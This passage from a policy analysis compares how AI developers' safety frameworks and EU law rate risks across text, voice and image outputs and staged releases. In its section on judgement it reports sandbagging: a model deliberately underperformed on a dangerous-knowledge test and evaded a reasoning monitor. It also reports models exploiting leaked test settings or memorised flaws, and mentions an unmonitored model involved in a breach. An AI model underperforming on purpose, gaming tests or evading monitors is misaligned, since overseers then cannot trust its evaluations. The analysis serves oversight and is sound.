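No new version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, rated the model under the existing thresholds and linked to their 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a framework for documenting safety before training runs. Safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries use, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI did not say whether the new framework would replace, add to or become part of the Preparedness Framework.

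The delay matters because the 2025 version contained no safeguards for models at Critical, its most serious level. OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI slowed down, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold, and it moved Astra's training and testing into more secure systems. It then released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Those steps may have been adequate, but readers have no published Critical standard to compare them with.

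### Modality in the latest system cards

The GPT-6 Astra card shows where modality appears in OpenAI's current practice. The "Vision" tests are in the chapter on general safety. OpenAI found that Astra generally did better on them than its predecessor, apart from a decline on hateful content that was not statistically significant. The severe-risk ratings are in a separate chapter organised by category.

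Images do count toward the biology rating, because some questions in the virology test include a picture. But the company publishes a single score for the whole test, so readers can't tell whether Astra did better or worse on those questions, and any difference had no separate effect on the rating. The pictures are also only input, so the card has no disagreement between outputs to resolve.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again arranged its capability results by risk category. The card covers two models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings:

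| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | below High |

The two models have different ratings for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI published both. It didn't need to combine them because each model can have its own safeguards. Text and voice ratings could also be listed in separate columns, but OpenAI's cards have columns for models, not modalities. Modality may still affect the safeguards, since the card includes a section called "Realtime Model Safeguards" and OpenAI generally uses "realtime" for products that hold live conversations.

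### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds by type of danger, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has no separate levels for each modality. Anthropic's Claude models have mainly produced text, so the company has had less reason than OpenAI to write a rule for modality ratings that disagree.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons, but it couldn't rule this out, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. The safeguards on the deployed product were narrowly aimed at that one category and were meant to leave nearly all other requests alone. Under the policy in force at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

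A third version of the policy, from February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together to assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic could use a report to discuss a model whose voice was more dangerous than its text, as well as the risk of the two together. But the policy does not require a rating for each, so readers would depend on Anthropic to raise the subject.

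Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the most relevant of the three because it has had a critical capability level for harmful manipulation since September 2025. A model reaches this level if, through its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably cause severe harm. The definition covers spoken as well as written interactions, so a model could reach the level through voice alone, regardless of how persuasive its text is.

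Google bases its severe-risk conclusion for the voice model Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on tests of a text model. A definition that covers speech doesn't help much if the tests leave speech out. As at OpenAI, internal governance bodies make the decisions, and the framework has no formula for combining its categories.

Meta's first framework, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. It rated risk as moderate, high or critical, based on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Meta would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a critical-risk one. A single high-risk scenario was enough to block release, even if results elsewhere were good.

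Scenarios suit combined outputs better than a grid of separate scores does, because each scenario describes a whole route to harm. Meta could have written one in which a criminal uses text, voice and images together. But its framework had no ratings for modalities, and senior decision-makers judged the results. Meta said the science of testing was not yet robust enough to provide definitive numerical measures of risk.

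### What European law requires

The EU AI Act (2024) puts extra duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII.

One criterion is the model's input and output modalities, such as text-to-text or text-to-image. Under this criterion, the annex also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for judging "high-impact capabilities for each modality" and to special kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences. The other criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

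This is the clearest recognition in any of these documents that one threshold may not suit every modality. A level of ability that is routine in text might be exceptional in video. But the annex contains no numerical thresholds for any modality, and no rule for a model that is exceptional in one and ordinary in the rest. The Commission weighs the criteria together and its decision applies to the whole model, so it can't classify a model as having systemic risk in speech but not in text.

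The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use modality to decide an earlier question, whether a model counts as general-purpose. As a rough guide, a model does if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, written or spoken, or turn text into images or video. Grouping text with speech and separating both from images is sensible for measuring how general a model is, but it would hide the disagreement between GPT-4o's text and voice ratings for persuasion.

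The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out the duties in more detail. It is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories must explain how they will decide whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable.

The second test is stricter than checking each risk separately, because several risks that are each just acceptable may be too much in total. The Code gives no formula for this test but requires each developer to describe and justify its own method. In its public document, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category, allows a safety margin and considers the scale and probability of harm, but describes no method for adding up the categories. The overall judgement also has to cover categories, not modalities, so a developer could fully meet the requirement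 without publishing how it weighed text against voice.

Under the Code, every signatory must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and signatories are also expected to set measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation fits poorly with this. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is only a public summary of what OpenAI prepares under the Code, so the company may have given regulators more detail. But if regulators insisted on published tiers, OpenAI would again have to define how persuasive a model must be to reach each one, and decide whether to measure text, speech or both.

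### The documents compared

| | Ratings by modality? | How it combines ratings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | no | every category must pass | company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | no | reviews tiers in each category | OpenAI, with advice from the same group |
| Anthropic | no | safeguards by threshold; overall risk in reports since 2026 | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) |
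| Google DeepMind | no | separate levels for each category | internal governance bodies |
| Meta (2025) | no | one high-risk scenario blocks release | senior decision-makers |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | no, but modality is a criterion | weighs criteria together, without a formula | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | no | each risk and the overall risk must be acceptable | the developer, under the Commission's supervision |

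The second column is less alarming than it looks. If a threshold concerns what a model can do, it covers dangerous voice capabilities even though voice has no separate rating. The frameworks also concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and AI research, where text is usually the most useful output, so rating spoken computer code separately would waste testers' time.

The frameworks are weakest on manipulation, the category in which a voice or a face is most likely to matter. OpenAI has no tiers for it, Meta's 2025 framework left it out, and Google DeepMind has a definition that covers speech but has relied on tests of a text model. A developer whose model is rated low for manipulation in text but high in voice would find almost no guidance in any of these frameworks.

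The third column shows that the developers agree more than their different terms suggest. None of them averages ratings across categories or lets safe results in one category make up for a dangerous result in another. If they treated text, voice and image ratings the same way, the highest of the three would normally decide whether a category needed stronger safeguards. This is an inference, and none of the developers has committed to it.

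### The case for judgement

The best argument for the "holistic judgment" that OpenAI uses for its thresholds is that test results differ greatly in quality, and people who write a formula in advance can't know which results will be unreliable.

OpenAI, for example, questioned a cyber test score that a fixed rule would have counted in full. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because the model had seen some old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from memory and used that. OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

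A faulty test can also be hard to spot from its score. In one biology test, models had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Someone had to read the transcripts to find that some early versions of Astra had worked out there was only one, because a setting in the test's software had "single_true" in its name. The released model scored 0%, so the leak didn't inflate its result, but OpenAI retired the test anyway.

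Models might lower their own scores. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions the model had failed on purpose. A rule that passed any model scoring below 80% would have passed Astra. A panel that knew about this ability could demand other evidence, but it would still have to suspect a problem.

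These problems are likely to be worse when the ratings come from different modalities, since a speech rating may rest on one small study or an inference from another model. A panel can give a well-tested rating more weight than a doubtful one. It can also decide that a high voice rating comes from impersonation, and call for controls on the voice instead of restrictions on everything the model writes. OpenAI instructs its advisory group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing severe risks, which would be hard with a single combined number.

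A fixed rule still depends on judgement. For three of the four current tests of whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI set preliminary thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 on a test with a threshold of 0.60, and 0.45 on one with a threshold of 0.75, so modest changes to the thresholds wouldn't have mattered. But if a future model scores 0.62 on the first test, the choice between a threshold of 0.60 and one of 0.65 will decide the result, and no formula for combining the tests can make that choice less subjective.

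### The case against it

The main objection to judgement is that outsiders can't check it. They can recalculate a maximum or an average from published ratings, but when a panel decides that a high voice rating doesn't matter, they can only read the panel's explanation, if it publishes one.

This is more serious because the standards behind the judgement are imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High standard for safeguards "super vague" and argues that it is very unclear how much assurance is enough. OpenAI lists safeguards it might use, such as refusals, monitoring and limits on access, and promises to choose ways of measuring each one, but the text doesn't commit it to a particular success rate. Two panels could both follow the rules and still disagree about whether a voice filter that stops, say, 95% of harmful calls "sufficiently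 minimizes" the risk.

The people who judge the risk work for the company that wants to release the model. Under the process in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the leadership can reject, though a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Outside experts may test the model or comment on the evidence, but mostly when OpenAI decides it is warranted.

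The Hugging Face incident shows that such judgements can fail even when nobody is trying to rush a launch. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the model responsible was not being monitored because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it. For models at or above a certain capability, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training and testing that involves tools, instead of judging which cases are dangerous. A developer that skips speech tests because it expects text to be the riskier output is relying on a similar judgement.

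Even well-informed readers struggle to judge whether a published rating is right. Mowshowitz doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he was not confident about this, partly because the models might recognise tests and hold back. He also praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High in AI self-improvement "rather than dodging", which implies that he thought the company could have avoided admitting it.

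Outsiders may not learn that a model's text and voice ratings disagreed. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the evaluations for each tracked category, its reasons for deploying a model and any other decisive information, though it may shorten or redact this for safety or to protect its intellectual property. It does not promise separate results for text and voice. If a panel considered a high voice rating and a low text rating, then settled on "below High" for the category, OpenAI could publish only that verdict and still keep its promise. The split in GPT-4o's persuasion ratings is public because OpenAI chose to report it.

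## Must the whole model be released or held back at once?

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch on text and leave voice off, or offer voice with limits. OpenAI released GPT-4o one type of output at a time, over ten months. A developer that does this may never need an overall rating. Combining the ratings for text, voice and images into one makes sense if the developer has only one decision to make.

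### Text, then voice, then pictures

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to produce text, speech and pictures before announcing it in May 2024, but at first released only its text output to customers. OpenAI attributed the delay partly to safety, saying that audio brought "a variety of novel risks", and partly to the work still needed on infrastructure and usability.

While OpenAI held back GPT-4o's own voice, ChatGPT could still talk through its older Voice Mode. This chain of three programs took an average of 2.8 or 5.4 seconds to reply, depending on the text model. GPT-4o's voice took about a third of a second and could laugh, sing and express emotion. OpenAI was therefore holding back only faster, more expressive speech and the ability to imitate voices.

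By August 2024 the new voice had reached a small group of users in a limited trial. GPT-4o could speak only in preset voices, which OpenAI had created with voice actors. The company enforced this limit in two ways. It trained the model on replies that matched a voice sample in its instructions, and its voice classifier cut off any speech that didn't match the chosen voice. OpenAI reported these results for the classifier:

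| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of wrong voices that the classifier caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The test included other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and recordings of people. OpenAI didn't publish the number of clips, so the perfect recall could come from a few dozen clips or many thousands.

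The classifier's precision may not hold in real use because it depends on how common wrong voices are. If half the English test clips contained one, a precision of 0.96 would mean the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal clips. If only one clip in a thousand had a wrong voice in real use, that same error rate would make about 98% of alarms false. OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than necessary. That seems reasonable, since ending a harmless conversation is less serious than missing a wrong voice, which could let the model impersonate someone.

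Image generation followed in March 2025 with its own safety document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). Some of the safeguards for image generation had no equivalent in speech. For example, users couldn't edit photographs of children, and a classifier checked uploaded pictures for children. It caught 97% of the realistic pictures of children in OpenAI's test, but about a fifth of the pictures it flagged showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

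The rules on real people also differed between images and voice. GPT-4o could draw adult public figures unless they opted out, which OpenAI defended as useful for education, satire and political speech, but it couldn't imitate anyone's voice. If OpenAI had made a single decision on impersonation for the whole model, it would have had to ban the pictures or allow the voices.

OpenAI released the outputs separately but did not test each one fully. In a footnote to the addendum, it wrote that the launch of image generation "did not trigger additional Preparedness evaluations" beyond the original ones for GPT-4o. Those evaluations had produced ratings of severe risks from text and, in one category, from voice, but none from images. Yet OpenAI warned that, without safeguards, the image generator could provide schematics and instructions for making weapons. It may have reasoned that a picture would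 add little to what GPT-4o could already write, but it didn't publish that argument.

### From preset voices to custom ones

OpenAI had already made separate release decisions within a single modality. Its speech generator Voice Engine, developed in late 2022, can copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company used it for ChatGPT's preset voices in September 2023 and for six preset voices in its API (the service other developers use to build on its models) that November. OpenAI let only a small group of partners create new voices.

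In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024), OpenAI decided not to release its synthetic voice technology widely, citing "serious risks" that it considered especially pressing in an election year. It also set two conditions for any broad release of such technology, by itself or others. The service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and a "no-go voice list" should block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

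OpenAI loosened the limit gradually. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to custom voices, but still only for eligible customers. On October 16, 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI let every API customer create a voice from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice".

| | Who can create a voice | Main safeguards |
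|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine, March 2024 | a few trusted partners | speaker's consent, disclosure to listeners, watermark, monitoring |
| From a recording, autumn 2026 | eligible customers | recorded consent in the same voice as the sample |
| From a description, autumn 2026 | all API customers | no imitation of named people or fictional characters, no children's voices, disclosure to listeners |

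It makes sense that OpenAI places more restrictions on copying a voice from a recording, the more dangerous method, because it can reproduce a particular private person's voice. The speaker has to read a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejects a sample from a different speaker. This meets the first of the 2024 conditions. A fraudster could try to get around the check by having another company's cloning tool read the sentence, but someone whose clone was good enough to pass would have little need for OpenAI's tool.

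The second condition is harder to check. OpenAI doesn't mention a no-go list in its guide to custom voices, though it may have one. It tells developers not to ask for a named person or public figure, but someone could describe a celebrity's accent, age, pitch and hoarseness without giving a name. An organisation can save up to 100 described voices and could keep the one closest to the celebrity's.

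OpenAI has also relaxed a 2024 rule that barred its partners from letting individual users create their own voices. The 100-voice limit now explicitly covers voices that a developer's application creates for its customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI added a hidden watermark to GPT-Live's speech in both ChatGPT and the API. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), anyone can use a public tool to check a supported audio file for the watermark. This could help an investigator who has a recording of a scam, but it's unlikely to help the victim during the call.

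### When the developer publishes the weights

A company that hosts its model can withdraw part of it after release. *Faster, Cheaper Multimodality* recounts that OpenAI withdrew one of GPT-4o's voices in 2024 after the actor Scarlett Johansson said it sounded "eerily" like her own. OpenAI, which denied imitating her, could remove the voice for everyone. A developer that has published its model's weights can't do this, because other people have copies.

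In June 2024, Meta tried to hold back only part of a model. Its Chameleon models could produce both text and images, but Meta (2024) released versions with text output only. It said that "risks remain" despite its safety work and that it was not releasing the image generator "at this time".

Outsiders restored Chameleon's picture output the next month. Chameleon produces a picture as a series of tokens, much as it produces a sentence, and the published weights still contained what it had learned from pictures. In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) retrained only the part of the smaller model's last layer that scores picture tokens, which is fewer than 40 million of about 7 billion parameters, or 0.6%. The retraining used 5,859 pictures and took about half an hour on eight graphics processors.

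The restored model could illustrate a recipe or draw dinosaurs in Times Square. Chern and colleagues showed examples instead of measuring picture quality, so it isn't clear how close its pictures came to those of the generator Meta had withheld. Meta had safety-trained the models it released, but Chern and colleagues warned that they hadn't safety-trained the image output of the version they made available for download.

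On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech generator that can produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Eleven days later, it tried to withdraw the tool by removing the code. Microsoft explained on the project page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it did so because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it didn't describe the misuse.

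In an earlier version of that notice, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". No developer can guarantee this for software that people have already downloaded. In 2026 Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of one version, and a larger version was available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Microsoft was more cautious with a smaller, real-time version that December. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied the voices in an encoded form and asked anyone who wanted a different voice to contact its team. This restriction resembles OpenAI's preset voices, but the model runs on the user's computer, where Microsoft can't check its output. Chameleon is a reason to doubt that such a limit would stop a determined user.

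### When another tool supplies the missing output

People can still have a model's text read aloud if its developer withholds its voice output. The small VibeVoice model can start speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text, and it accepts text while another model is still writing it. Anyone can connect it to a chatbot that has no voice output.

A low voice rating therefore doesn't cover all the ways people might hear a model's words. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk of GPT-4o's speech low and that of its text medium. A campaigner could have asked GPT-4o for a written argument and had another company's speech generator read it aloud. Whether the result would have been more persuasive than GPT-4o's own speech is unknown, but OpenAI's decision about the model's voice would not have affected it.

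The benefit of withholding an output depends on how good the substitute is and how many people would use it. Suppose a model's voice would deceive 10 of every 100 people fraudsters call, and a voice from an outside tool would deceive 8. Withholding the model's voice would prevent all 10 deceptions if no fraudsters switched to the outside tool, 6 if half of them did, and 2 if they all did.

Withholding only a model's text output does little to contain dangerous instructions if the model will say them aloud, because users can transcribe the speech. Deciding separately on text, voice and images works better when the danger comes from something users can't get by transcribing speech or reading text aloud, such as an imitation of a particular person's voice or a convincing photograph. Even then, the developer has to consider whether another generator can already produce the same thing.

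### When the model moves to another product

Many safeguards are part of the product around a model, so they don't automatically carry over when the model is used elsewhere. When OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, which focused on risks in ChatGPT, outside testers were still examining the API. A developer using the API may write its own instructions, design its own app and serve a different group of users.

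A classifier that serves as a safeguard by allowing only a few preset voices may need redesigning once customers can add their own. It could still check that the model keeps to the voice the customer chose, but not whether the customer had any right to use that voice.

New features can also add up. For its July 2026 system card, OpenAI tested GPT-Live as it works in ChatGPT, with OpenAI's own text models behind it and a fixed set of voices. The OpenAI changelog records three later additions to the API:

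- September 10: developers can connect GPT-Live-1 to their own system for reasoning and tools.
- October 16: any API customer can create a voice from a description.
- November 2: any organisation can have GPT-Live make outgoing phone calls.

A developer can now invent a voice, choose the model that supplies the answers and have the resulting system phone people. Each addition has ordinary uses, such as confirming a restaurant booking, but together they also provide most of what someone needs to run an automated phone scam. The July testers looked for scams and impersonation, but they could not have tested this combination in its current form. OpenAI may have tested it later without publishing the results.

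The company's framework calls for a new assessment when a significant new feature makes an earlier report out of date, but three modest features could each seem too small to require one. In July OpenAI promised to reassess GPT-Live's cybersecurity safeguards before giving it more tools. A similar promise for new voices and phone lines would address the risk of fraud more directly.

### One decision or several

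Whether a developer can decide on text, voice and image output separately depends mainly on who hosts the model, whether each output can be switched off, and whether other tools can supply it.

| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model, can switch the output off, and no other tool supplies it well | a separate decision for each output |
| The developer hosts the model, but other tools can supply the output | separate decisions, with the text judged as if people will also hear or see it |
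| The same dangerous content is available through several outputs | one decision about that content |
| The developer publishes the weights | one decision, covering every output that users could restore |

Switching off one type of output can leave some of its risks in place. A hosted model with no image generator can still write code that draws a diagram, so turning off image generation would stop it from faking a photograph but not from showing how to assemble a device. The developer has to test the remaining outputs to check whether the harm it is worried about is gone.

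The answers also change over time. In 2024 OpenAI could keep voice cloning from most of its own customers, but that limit becomes less useful each time someone else publishes a capable speech generator. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should make a single decision about the whole model before doing so, even if it hosts the model at first and releases one type of output at a time.
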